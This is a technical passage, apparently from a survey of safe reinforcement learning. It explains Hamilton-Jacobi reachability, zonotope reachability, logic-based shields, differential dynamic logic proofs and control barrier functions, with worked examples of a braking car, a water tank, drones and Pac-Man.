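Hamilton-Jacobi reachability applies the same backward reasoning to continuous states and replaces the labels "safe" and "deleted" with a number. Its inputs are the equations of motion *f*, bounds on the control *u* and the disturbance *w*, and a function ℓ(*x*) that is positive in permitted states *x* and zero or negative in forbidden ones. For the car, ℓ can be the distance to the wall. The method computes a value V(*x*), the lowest ℓ that the system reaches when the controller makes the best choices and the disturbance is the worst possible. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, write the calculation for discrete time steps *k*:

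V(*x*, *k*) = min( ℓ(*x*), max_u min_w V(*f*(*x*, *u*, *w*), *k* + 1) )

V is computed backwards from the final step, where it equals ℓ. As the steps become shorter, this calculation turns into a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which programs solve on a grid of states.

For the car, V can be worked out by hand. Without wind, V = *d* − *v*²/12, the distance that remains after the car has braked fully to a stop. At 30 metres and 18 m/s, this margin is 3 metres. While the car moves, V changes at a rate of −*v* − *va*/6, which is zero under full braking and negative otherwise, so only full braking preserves the margin. If wind can accelerate the car forwards by up to 1 m/s², only 5 m/s² of braking remains in the worst case. V becomes *d* − *v*²/10, and the margin falls to −2.4 metres, so the same state is no longer safe.

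The calculation treats the disturbance as an opponent that sees each control action and responds at once. Wind does not respond to the controls, but *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that one of the possible disturbances will still happen to be the worst for the chosen controls, so a guarantee has to cover it.

The output is a safe set, where V is not negative, and a controller that keeps the system inside it. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) uses the two as a filter. The agent may do anything while V is positive, and the safe controller takes over when V reaches zero. This restricts the agent as little as possible, but it requires constant monitoring. If the agent holds each action for half a second, full throttle at 30 metres and 18 m/s takes V from 3 to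 −9.3 metres before the filter can react. A filter that acts at intervals must therefore calculate V one action ahead, as in the calculation of the safe accelerations, or take over while V is still safely above zero.

The guarantee assumes that the equations and bounds are right and that the controller knows the full state. It also depends on the accuracy of the grid. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) compared their solver with a standard library on a four-variable problem. With the default settings, their unsafe set was more than 7% smaller, mainly because the two programs handled the edge of the grid and the smoothing of the solution differently. After they aligned these settings, the difference was at most 0.6%. Grid solutions converge to the true one as the grid becomes finer, but the solution on a given grid can classify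 some unsafe states as safe, so a strict proof must allow for numerical error.

### How far grids reach

Estimates of the practical limit range from four to six variables. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) puts it at five and reports that attempts at seven with very coarse grids quickly accumulated errors. *OptimizedDP* (Bui, Giovanis and colleagues, 2022) reports solving problems with six variables, compared with four for an older standard toolbox, and puts the limit at six for a personal computer with 32 GB of memory. At four bytes per value, that memory holds a grid with about 45 points per variable for six variables and about 26 for seven.

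Recent progress has mostly been in speed. On a single workstation graphics card, Weekly and Bayen's solver recomputes a three-variable set 112 times a second and a four-variable set 61 times a second. A robot can therefore update its safe set when the wind changes, whereas earlier systems relied on a set computed before the mission. But the four-variable grid had only 31 points per variable. With 51 points, the calculation took 0.22 seconds, about 14 times as long, and a fifth variable at that resolution would multiply the number of cells by 51. Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that their solver reduces the constant factors and leaves the growth with dimension unchanged.

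Bansal and colleagues describe how to split certain large systems into smaller, overlapping ones without losing accuracy, which made it possible to compute exact sets for a ten-variable model of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Where no exact split exists, treating a shared variable as a disturbance keeps the result safe but makes it more conservative. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) combined splitting with adaptive grids and the reuse of earlier solutions, and updated safe sets at least ten times faster than before in simulations of quadrotors in wind.

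A filter also needs V only near the present state. *A Primal-Dual Method for Optimal Control and Trajectory Generation in High-Dimensional Systems* (Kirchner, Hewer and colleagues, 2017) uses an optimization formula to compute V at single points. This takes milliseconds, and the computing time grows roughly polynomially with the number of variables. However, according to Bansal and colleagues, the formula applies to linear systems.

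### Set-based reachability

Another approach works forwards from the present state. It computes a set that contains every state the system could reach under a proposed action, and accepts the action only if the whole set is safe. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) relies mainly on this method. It suits driving because the car only has to check its actions in the current traffic situation, and nobody could list every situation in advance.

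The computer needs a compact way to store such sets, and a common choice is the zonotope. It consists of a centre *c* and a list of vectors g₁ to g_p, called generators:

Z = {*c* + β₁g₁ + … + β_p g_p : each β between −1 and 1}

In two dimensions, a zonotope is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel, such as a rectangle or a regular hexagon. A program moves a zonotope forward through linear equations of motion by multiplying its centre and each of its generators by a matrix. It adds a disturbance by appending more generators.

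Suppose the car is 40 metres from the wall at 18 m/s. Its sensors may be wrong by up to 0.5 metres and 0.2 m/s, and a steady gust can change its acceleration by up to 1 m/s² in either direction. The filter checks an acceleration of −4 m/s² for half a second. The resulting zonotope is centred at 31.5 metres and 16 m/s. Its generators are (0.5, 0) for the error in distance, (−0.1, 0.2) for the error in speed and (−0.125, 0.5) for the gust. Adding their absolute values in each coordinate shows that the car will be at least 30.77 metres from the wall and no faster than 16.7 m/s. This worst case satisfies *v*² ≤ 10*d*, the safe set for a wind of this strength, so the filter accepts the action. Full throttle would put even the centre of the zonotope outside the safe set.

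The check takes a set of current states, an action, a model with bounded disturbances, and a safe set in which the prediction must end. It determines whether that one action is safe, but does not find all the safe states. Krasowski and colleagues computed a control-invariant set in advance for their experiments. Alternatively, predicting several steps ahead with a backup policy defines a safe set implicitly, as a later section explains.

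Zonotopes scale much better than grids. With *n* variables and *p* generators, one step takes about *n*²*p* multiplications. If *p* stays proportional to *n*, doubling the number of variables multiplies this work by eight, whereas it squares the number of points on a grid. When the equations are nonlinear, the program replaces them with linear ones and adds the largest possible error as a further disturbance. This errs on the side of safety, but Bansal and Tomlin warn that the result may be far too conservative, especially when there are other disturbances. The filter may then reject every action it checks even though a safe one exists.

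### A quadrotor that learned in the air

In an early demonstration of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability on a real learning machine, Fisac and colleagues let a quadrotor learn to follow a changing target height between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. The safety model had only two variables, height and vertical speed, and allowed for unexplained accelerations of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. A separate controller kept the quadrotor level. The researchers computed V and the safe controller in advance and stored them as tables for the filter to look up in flight.

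The flight began in mid-air with all the weights of the learning controller set to zero, so the drone immediately fell. At the boundary of the safe set, the filter switched to full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor. The drone never crashed, but for a while the filter intervened repeatedly, which slowed the learning because the agent could learn little about the effects of its own commands while they were being overridden. After about 40 seconds the agent managed to climb towards its target, and after 60 seconds it was roughly following the target.

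In another flight, the researchers switched on a fan near the floor. The model did not include the fan's airflow, and with the filter alone the drone hit the ground repeatedly. In a second version, the drone compared its measured accelerations with those the model predicted, detected the mismatch and stayed away from the disturbed air. This check estimates how likely the model is to be right at the drone's current state, so it gives only a local, probabilistic guarantee.

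Fisac and colleagues also proved that the disturbance bound only has to hold in the states where V equals some fixed, nonnegative value. In the car example, if the bound is right in every state with a margin of exactly 3 metres, the safe controller can keep the car from dropping below that margin, even if the bound is wrong closer to the wall. It is hard to know while the system is running whether such a value exists.

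### Neural approximations

For systems with more variables, researchers replace the grid with a neural network that estimates V. Bansal and Tomlin's DeepReach trains this network without examples of correct values. The training program measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at randomly chosen states and times, and adjusts the weights to reduce this error, called the residual. Training begins at the final time, where V is known to equal ℓ, and gradually works backwards. Bansal and Tomlin tested DeepReach on a collision problem with nine variables and a narrow-passage problem with ten.

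Feng and colleagues train a sequence of networks, each for a short stretch of time, and have tested the method on problems with up to 80 variables. In one test, two cars had to pass each other beside a stranded vehicle. All the starting states were safe by construction, and the network classified them as safe, but the learned controller still failed in 286 of 100,000 runs. They also tested a filter on a model car, which had three collisions in the first lap without the filter but completed ten laps without a collision when the filter was used.

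These are good results, but they are not hard guarantees. According to *ConDR* (2026), such a network gives the exact value only in the limit where the residual is zero at every state, and training only makes the residual small at the states it samples. Where the network's value is too high, the filter may treat an unsafe state as safe. Feng and colleagues address this statistically by certifying, with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, that the failure rate within part of the learned set is at most 1%. This is a strong probabilistic guarantee, but it still allows some failures.

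One remedy is to train the network so that its errors are harmless. *ConDR* does this by favoring residuals of the sign that makes the estimated unsafe set too large. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) reports a similar approach for a ten-variable quadrotor flying among spheres. The quadrotor's collision rates were 0.004% to 0.16%, compared with 0.10% to 13.2% for DeepReach. Among densely packed obstacles, however, the method recovered only 79% of the reference safe set. Cautious training alone does not restore the proof, since some collisions remained in every setting.

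To restore the proof, someone has to check the finished network. The induction proof works for any control-invariant set without forbidden states, so the network does not have to match the true V as long as the set it describes meets these two conditions. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) builds on a procedure that searches for states violating the conditions, retrains the network on them, and periodically uses mixed-integer programming, an exact optimization method, to try to certify the whole set. If this succeeds, the proof applies to a model of the system that the procedure also learns from sampled data, and it carries over to the real machine only as far as that model is right.

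## Shields: allowed actions derived by formal logic

Many safety rules concern the timing of events as well as the present state. For example, a valve may have to stay open for at least three seconds after it opens, to limit wear. Such a rule does not provide the list of forbidden states that backward elimination (previous section) starts from. A shield is a safety filter that a program computes from such a rule and a finite-state model of the system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to build one for a learning agent.

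### From a written rule to allowed actions

Their running example is a hot water tank. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy, but nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. In the smaller version used here, the tank must always hold between 1 and 5 litres, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least two seconds. Every second, 0 or 1 litre flows out, and 1 or 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The level therefore rises by 0 to 2 litres when the valve is open and falls by 0 or 1 litre when it is closed.

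1. The engineer writes the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". G means "always" and X means "at the next step":

   G(1 ≤ level ≤ 5) ∧ G((open ∧ X closed) → XX closed) ∧ G((closed ∧ X open) → XX open)

The middle part means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must still be closed at the step after that.

2. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a finite set of states that record what matters about the past. Here it needs four: open and free to switch, just opened, closed and free to switch, and just closed. Any breach of the rule leads to an additional error state.

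3. The engineer supplies an abstraction of the environment, a coarse finite model that must include everything the real system can do. Here it consists of the possible changes in level.

4. The program combines the two into a game with 5 × 4 = 20 permitted states. The agent sets the valve, and an opponent chooses the flows within their limits. The agent wins if the error state never occurs.

5. Backward elimination solves the game. It deletes "just opened" at 4 and 5 litres, because the valve must stay open for another second and 2 more litres could flow in. It also deletes "just closed" at 1 litre, because the tank could run dry. The remaining 17 states form the winning region, which is a control-invariant set.

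6. In each state, the shield allows only the actions that lead back into the winning region whatever the flows are.

When the valve is free to switch, the result is as follows.

| Level | If the valve is open | If the valve is closed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 litres | must close | must stay closed |
| 4 litres | must close | must stay closed |
| 3 litres | may do either | must stay closed |
| 2 litres | must stay open | must stay closed |
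| 1 litre | must stay open | must open |

At 2 litres, closing the valve would leave at least 1 litre after a second, which is a permitted level. But the valve would then have to stay closed for another second, and the tank could run dry, so the shield blocks the action. The tank in Alshiekh and colleagues' paper holds 100 litres and its valve must keep each setting for three seconds, which gives a game with 602 states. An open valve can add six litres in three seconds, so the shield does not let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

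Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way prevents all violations and interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, after that action, some environment consistent with the abstraction and the events so far could cause a violation no matter what the agent did later. But if the real system does something the abstraction rules out, the game enters a state that counts as permanently won, and the shield permits every action from then on. For example, a burst pipe could disable the tank's protection without triggering an alarm.

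The method works for rules that can be broken in a finite number of steps. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" cannot be broken this way, because a drone that has not arrived yet may still arrive later. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a shield can still help by keeping the drone out of states from which it can no longer arrive, such as those where its battery is too low.

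### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, so the learning algorithm has to be able to accept such a list. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. It works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. A post-shield has to stay in place after training, since the agent may never have learned to avoid the actions that the shield kept replacing.

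Alshiekh and colleagues tested both kinds of shield on small simulated problems. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured areas without hitting walls or a moving opponent, and in one of them it also had to avoid standing on a bomb for more than two steps. Computing the shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds. A simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield and learned faster than the unshielded car, which still crashed at the end of training. In the water tank, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

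The fourth test was the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented all violations of this rule without changing the score. The agent's only input was the screen, but the shield read the depth, oxygen reserve and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator, whereas a real submarine would have to measure them.

### Shields for systems with chance

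These shields treat every possible event alike, however improbable, and sometimes no permitted action remains. A probabilistic shield uses the probabilities in a Markov decision process instead. It starts from the risk of taking an action *a* in a state *s*, which is the probability of a violation within *h* steps if the agent takes *a* now and the safest actions afterwards:

risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × p_min(*s*′, *h* − 1)

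The sum runs over all possible next states *s*′. P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability of reaching *s*′, and p_min is the lowest probability of a violation over the remaining steps under any policy. A model checker, a program that analyses all behaviours of a finite model, calculates these values backwards from the last step. The horizon *h* is usually finite because even a tiny chance of failure at every step makes failure certain over unlimited time.

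The simplest rule allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky ones. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one instead and allow it if

δ × risk(*s*, *a*) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in *s*

With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. This helps when every action in a state is dangerous but some are much worse than others. However, if one action is risk-free, the rule blocks every action that carries any risk.

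Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the game *Pac-Man*, where the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase the player. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour from recorded games in small mazes, so the accuracy of the calculated risks depended on these estimates. Leaving out the dots, which do not affect safety, reduced the model of a typical maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². This was still far too many to analyse at once, so they looked only ten steps ahead, treated each ghost separately and split the calculation into pieces of roughly a million states. The calculation for the largest maze took about six hours on a single processor core.

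Across 300 training games in the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the win rate from 4% to 84%. With two ghosts in a larger maze, the win rate rose from 4% to 40%, and with three ghosts from 1% to 7%. In the largest maze, which had four ghosts, the agent never won with or without the shield, although the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. Several ghosts can take more than ten steps to surround the player, and the shield did not look far enough ahead to prevent this. The agents were also simple, with three hand-chosen inputs.

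### Why thresholds on single actions are not enough

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of the whole run. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, an agent takes four steps, and at each step it chooses either action A, which is harmless, or action B, which causes a failure with probability 0.1. The specification limits the total probability of failure to 0.1, so the agent may take B only once. However, a shield that applies the 0.1 threshold to each action allows B at every step, because the risk of B is always 0.1 if the agent chooses A from then on. An agent that always takes B fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

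A shield could address this by keeping track of the risks the agent has already taken. Könighofer and colleagues see drawbacks in this approach: such a shield restricts the agent because of past risks that turned out well, and the known methods tend to be conservative and hard to compute. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more basic obstacle that memory alone cannot remove.

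Heck and colleagues want a shield to have two properties. A shield is safe if the probability of failure stays within the limit whatever policy the agent follows. It is maximally permissive if it never changes the actions of a policy that already meets the limit. When the limit is zero, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues has both properties. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state system for which no shield has both.

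In their counterexample for a limit of 50%, a coin toss sends a robot into either the left or the right room. In each room, one action is harmless and the other destroys the robot. A policy that takes the destructive action in only one room, whether left or right, fails with probability 50%, which is within the limit. A policy that takes it in both rooms always fails.

Suppose the robot is in the left room and proposes the destructive action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the policy that would have been harmless in the right room, so it is not maximally permissive. If the shield allows the action, it must block it in the right room, because otherwise the third policy would always fail. But that interferes with the policy that is destructive only in the right room. The correct decision depends on what the robot would have done in the other room, which a single run never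 reveals.

The theorem applies to shields that see only the run so far and the agent's choices during it. A program that could also query the policy on rooms the robot never entered would have the missing information, but it would be verifying the policy itself, which a later section covers.

### Shields that use the history

Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. Their optimistic shield adds up how much riskier the agent's choices have been than the safest ones, weighting each by the probability of reaching that point. It permits every action until the total exceeds a budget, which is the limit minus the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve. The shield never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but it can let an unsafe policy through. In the coin example, the destructive action brings the total to 0.5 in either room. This equals the budget but doesn't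 exceed it, so the shield allows the action in both rooms.

The pessimistic shield assumes the opposite, that the agent would make the worst possible choices wherever the current run did not go. It is safe, but it blocks the destructive action in both rooms, and in the experiments it allowed little more than a shield with a limit of zero.

Saturated shields lie between these extremes. They are safe, but would become unsafe if they allowed any further policy. In the coin example, one such shield permits the destructive action only in the left room and another only in the right. Heck and colleagues construct saturated shields from logs of an agent's behaviour. Their program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then tries adding each recorded choice, together with the history that led to it. It recalculates the highest probability of failure under any policy the enlarged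 shield would allow, and keeps the addition only if this probability stays within the limit. The order matters, because adding an unimportant choice early can leave too little of the permitted risk for a useful one later.

The program can also extend the shield while the agent is operating, but only between episodes. If it extended the shield during an episode, it could allow the destructive action in the left room on runs that go left and in the right room on runs that go right. Each addition would look acceptable by itself, but the robot would fail on every run.

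The table gives some of the results for agents that pursue reward without regard for safety. The zero-risk shield is the original kind, and the threshold shield allows a fixed amount of additional risk per action. The history-based shield was built in advance from logs. Each cell gives the probability of failure and then, for the shields, the share of the agent's choices that they allowed.

| Task | Limit | No shield | Zero-risk shield | Threshold shield | History-based shield |
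|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 10% | 12.5% | 0%; 2% | 0%; 2% | 10%; 20% |
| Power management | 5% | 47.9% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; 100% | 5%; 85% |
| Drone delivery, smaller grid | 20% | 24% | 0%; 21% | 24%; 100% | 20%; 66% |
| Drone delivery, larger grid | 20% | 91.2% | 0%; 16% | 13.9%; 92% | 20%; 74% |

In three of these four cases, the threshold shield behaved either like the zero-risk shield or like no shield at all. In the larger drone task, it did better than the history-based shield on both measures, but it had no guarantee of doing so. The history-based shield met every limit, as the proof guarantees.

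The shields needed modest computing resources. On models with up to 87,000 states, they added less than 500 MB of memory, and even the version that grew during operation answered at least 700 queries a second. Most shields came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 recorded choices. But the calculations require the engineer to know every transition probability exactly, which is difficult outside a benchmark.

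*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall) instead trains policies that account for their remaining safety budget. Its shield requires a policy that does this, whereas the shields of Heck and colleagues work with any policy.

### Proofs in differential dynamic logic

A car moves continuously, so a finite model of it is either coarse or very large. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer avoided the finite model by using a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They called their approach justified speculative control, and Könighofer and colleagues regard it as closely related to shielding.

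Differential dynamic logic is a language for statements about programs that control physical systems. Its programs can contain free choices and differential equations as well as ordinary commands, and the formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of the program α. For the car and the wall, with maximum braking *B* and at most *T* seconds between decisions, the statement to prove is

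*v*² ≤ 2*Bd* → [(choose *a*; drive for at most *T* seconds)\*] *d* ≥ 0

The star means "repeat any number of times", and "drive" stands for the equations of motion. "Choose *a*" always permits full braking. It permits a different acceleration, if this would not stop the car within *T* seconds, only when

(*v* + *aT*)² ≤ 2*B*(*d* − *vT* − ½*aT*²)

The proof is again by induction. An expert uses the prover to show that each round preserves *v*² ≤ 2*Bd*. For the braking example in the previous section, the test gives the same safe accelerations, but one proof now covers all values of *B* and *T*, every point on the road, and the motion between decisions.

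The test also serves as a runtime monitor. The agent may choose any acceleration that passes, and the car brakes if the proposed one fails.

A second monitor compares the car's measured motion with the equations, which helps only if it detects an error in the model while there is still time to act. If the car starts braking fully at 18 m/s, 30 metres from the wall, the equations predict that half a second later it will be 21.75 metres away and moving at 15 m/s. On ice that allows only 2 m/s² of braking, it would be 21.25 metres away and moving at 17 m/s. The monitor would detect the difference if the sensors were accurate enough, but by then the car would need about 72 metres to stop.

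Fulton and Platzer's agent responds to such a mismatch by setting aside its usual goal and trying to learn how to return to states that the model describes. The proof does not cover this phase. In 2018 they tested several versions of the scheme in a simple simulation of adaptive cruise control, where a car follows another without hitting it. They report that the agent kept the performance benefits of learning while it stayed within the verified choices. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because cruise control has few variables and a one-line safety condition.

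*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) extended the idea to several candidate models. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every model still compatible with its observations. A car with one model for dry roads and one for ice would drive slowly enough for ice until it had ruled ice out. The guarantee holds as long as at least one of the candidates is right. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) develops this further with proofs that contain unknown quantities, which the program narrows down as it collects data.

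### Tools, effort and expertise

Few reinforcement learning researchers use shields, although the theory is well developed. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to a lack of convenient tools and the difficulty of writing the model. Tempest, the only shield-synthesis tool for probabilistic systems they know of, ran from the command line, and users had to write their own code to connect its output to a learning program. Their new Python library, Tempestpy, makes that connection automatically. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a risk threshold. The library calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and then acts as a pre-shield or a post-shield.

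They demonstrated it in two grid worlds, averaging the results over five training runs. In the first, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of sliding north or south. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agents earned high rewards early and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In the second, an adversary patrolled the grid, and the shield allowed no risk at all, even if the adversary made the worst possible moves. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal while consistently avoiding the adversary, which the unshielded agent never learned to do.

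Pranger and Könighofer write that such a shield provably enforces its threshold. With a threshold of zero, the agent commits no violations, provided the model is right and the agent starts in a safe state. A threshold of 1% limits the risk of each action, but the chance of failure over a whole run can still exceed 1%, by the argument of Heck and colleagues.

Writing the model still takes the most work. The person writing it has to know a specialised modelling language and decide which features of the environment matter for safety. Omitting irrelevant features makes the calculation feasible, but the guarantee is invalid if a relevant one is missing. Tempestpy writes the model automatically for the grid worlds it comes with, but users have to write it themselves for any other environment. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle billions of states, but Tempest stores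 each state individually and is limited to small state spaces. Differential dynamic logic removes this limit but requires someone who can find the right invariant and guide the proof.

The user must also supply a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. In a grid world, this can be as simple as reading off two coordinates. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that writing such a function by hand often takes a lot of work and may be practically impossible for complex observations such as images. They trained a network to do the translation, which substantially reduced violations during training but did not eliminate them. A shield that relies on such a network can block the wrong actions when the network outputs the wrong state, even if the shield's logic is correct.

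## Control barrier functions: correcting actions near the boundary

A shield for a water valve only has to choose between open and closed, but a car can accelerate at any rate within its limits. When the policy proposes an unsafe acceleration, a filter can therefore search for the closest safe one, which Krasowski and colleagues call action projection. Control barrier functions make this search fast enough for a robot's control loop. They also let the filter intervene gradually, whereas the Hamilton-Jacobi filter described earlier doesn't intervene until the system reaches the edge of the safe set.

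### The barrier condition

A barrier function *h* assigns a number to every state. The number is zero or positive exactly on the safe set and negative everywhere else (some papers reverse the sign). An action meets the barrier condition if

ḣ ≥ −α(*h*)

Here ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes under the action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The smaller *h* is, the more slowly it can fall, and at zero it cannot fall at all. The simplest choice multiplies *h* by a positive constant, also written α, and *h* then never drops below *h*(0)e^(−αt). For example, if *h* starts at 36 and α is 1, *h* is at least 13.2 after one second and at least 0.24 after five.

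Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem Nagumo published in the 1940s, which requires only that *h* does not fall at the boundary. They show that a controller that meets the barrier condition everywhere keeps the system in the safe set, provided its actions do not change too abruptly from one state to the next and *h* has a nonzero slope at the boundary. Conversely, if some controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded set, a function *h* with a nonzero slope at that set's boundary is a valid barrier function.

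For the car with 6 m/s² brakes, the safe set is *v*² ≤ 12*d*, so a natural choice is *h* = 12*d* − *v*². This is twelve times the distance that would remain after full braking. The distance falls at the rate *v* and the speed changes at the rate *a*, which gives

ḣ = −12*v* − 2*va*

At 30 metres and 18 m/s, *h* is 360 − 324 = 36, and the condition becomes

−216 − 36*a* ≥ −36α

*a* ≤ −6 + α

With α = 1 the car must brake at 5 m/s² or more, and with α = 2 at 4 m/s² or more. At the same speed but farther from the wall, the condition is looser. A filter with α = 1 begins to restrict full throttle at 51 metres, and one with α = 2 at 39 metres, although the car could still stop from 27 metres. A smaller α therefore makes the filter more conservative, but the braking starts earlier and more gently. Under some older definitions, *h* could not decrease anywhere in the safe set, so the car would have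 to brake fully whenever it moved, however far away the wall was.

### The nearest safe action

In many machines, the action *u* enters the equations of motion linearly, so twice the force has twice the effect. ḣ is then linear in *u* as well, and the barrier condition takes the form *p*·*u* ≥ *q*, where the vector *p* and the number *q* depend only on the current state. The filter has to solve

minimise |*u* − *u*_policy|² subject to *p*·*u* ≥ *q*

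This is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Each additional obstacle or actuator limit adds another linear constraint. If the barrier condition is the only constraint and the policy's action violates it, the answer is a formula:

*u* = *u*_policy + (*q* − *p*·*u*_policy) *p* / |*p*|²

Suppose a robot can set its velocity directly and a post is 2 metres ahead. With *h* as the distance to the post and α = 1, the robot may approach the post at up to 2 m/s. If the policy proposes 3 m/s forwards and 1 m/s to the left, the filter reduces the forward speed to 2 m/s and leaves the leftward speed unchanged.

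Calculating the correction takes little compute. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (Rahmadiansah, 2026) finds the exact solution for a simulated drone near three obstacles by comparing at most 29 candidate accelerations. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of constraints, so engineers usually include only nearby obstacles.

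### Failure between samples

The proof assumes that the filter corrects the action continuously, but a computer chooses an action and holds it until the next sample. The table shows what happens if the car starts at 30 metres and 18 m/s and, for half a second, holds the weakest braking that the condition permits.

| α | Permitted acceleration | Distance left after 0.5 s | Distance needed to stop |
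|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 m/s² | 21.6 m | 20.0 m |
| 2 | −4 m/s² | 21.5 m | 21.3 m |
| 5 | −1 m/s² | 21.1 m | 25.5 m |

With α = 5, the car meets the condition when the filter checks it, but half a second later it can no longer avoid the wall. A smaller α helps in this state but not in every state. If the car is standing still 10 centimetres from the wall, ḣ is zero whatever the acceleration, so every action passes for any α, including full throttle, which would move the car 25 centimetres in half a second.

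Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derive corrected conditions that keep the system safe between samples as well. In the sign convention used here, one of them is

ḣ ≥ −(γ/*T*)*h* + ½*T*η

*T* is the time between samples, γ is a number above 0 and up to 1, and η is a bound on how fast ḣ can fall. The last term allows for the largest possible fall in ḣ before the next sample. In the car, ḣ falls fastest under full throttle, by 32 per second. With *T* = 0.5 and γ = 1, the condition becomes ḣ ≥ −2*h* + 8, which at 30 metres and 18 m/s requires *a* ≤ −4.22 m/s². The exact limit, calculated in the section on safe sets, is −3.89 m/s², so the correction results in 0.33 m/s² more braking than necessary. It also blocks the car standing near the wall, but it is too strict. Within 33 centimetres of the wall, no acceleration satisfies the condition,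 not even zero, although the car could safely stay where it is.

The space such a correction wastes depends heavily on the bound. Breeden and colleagues simulated a vehicle steering around an obstacle with a radius of 10 units and calculated how wide a strip around the obstacle each method might close off. At ten updates per second, the condition above needed a strip of only 0.013 units, compared with 0.54 for a simpler correction. An earlier published bound gave 10⁴² units, which would rule out all movement. Updating ten times as often shrinks the 0.013-unit strip by a factor of 100 and the 0.54-unit strip by 10. In a corridor 0.3 units wide, only the vehicle using the condition above got through.

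Engineers can also predict the next state and apply the condition directly to it:

*h*(next state) ≥ (1 − λ) × *h*(current state), with λ between 0 and 1

With λ = 1 this gives the car's exact limit of −3.89 m/s², and with λ = 0.5 it requires −4.93 m/s². The inequality alone guarantees safety only at the sampling times. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) develops a related condition that also guarantees safety between them.

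### Barrier filters in reinforcement learning

The discrete condition is the basis of RL-CBF, the first major combination of barrier functions with reinforcement learning. In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) start with a rough model of the system and estimate the missing part from data using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also gives a margin of error for each prediction. The quadratic program requires the barrier condition to hold even at the unfavourable end of this margin. As data accumulate, the margin shrinks and the filter becomes less conservative.

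Cheng and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, the agent had to balance a pendulum and keep it within one radian (57 degrees) of upright, starting from a model in which the mass and length were 40% too high. In the second, it drove the fourth of five cars in congested traffic and tried to save fuel while staying at least two metres from its neighbours. Its model ignored friction and described the other drivers inaccurately. They combined the filter with two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, and observed no violations during training. Without the filter, both algorithms repeatedly let the pendulum leave its range, and almost all of their driving trials included collisions, even late in training.

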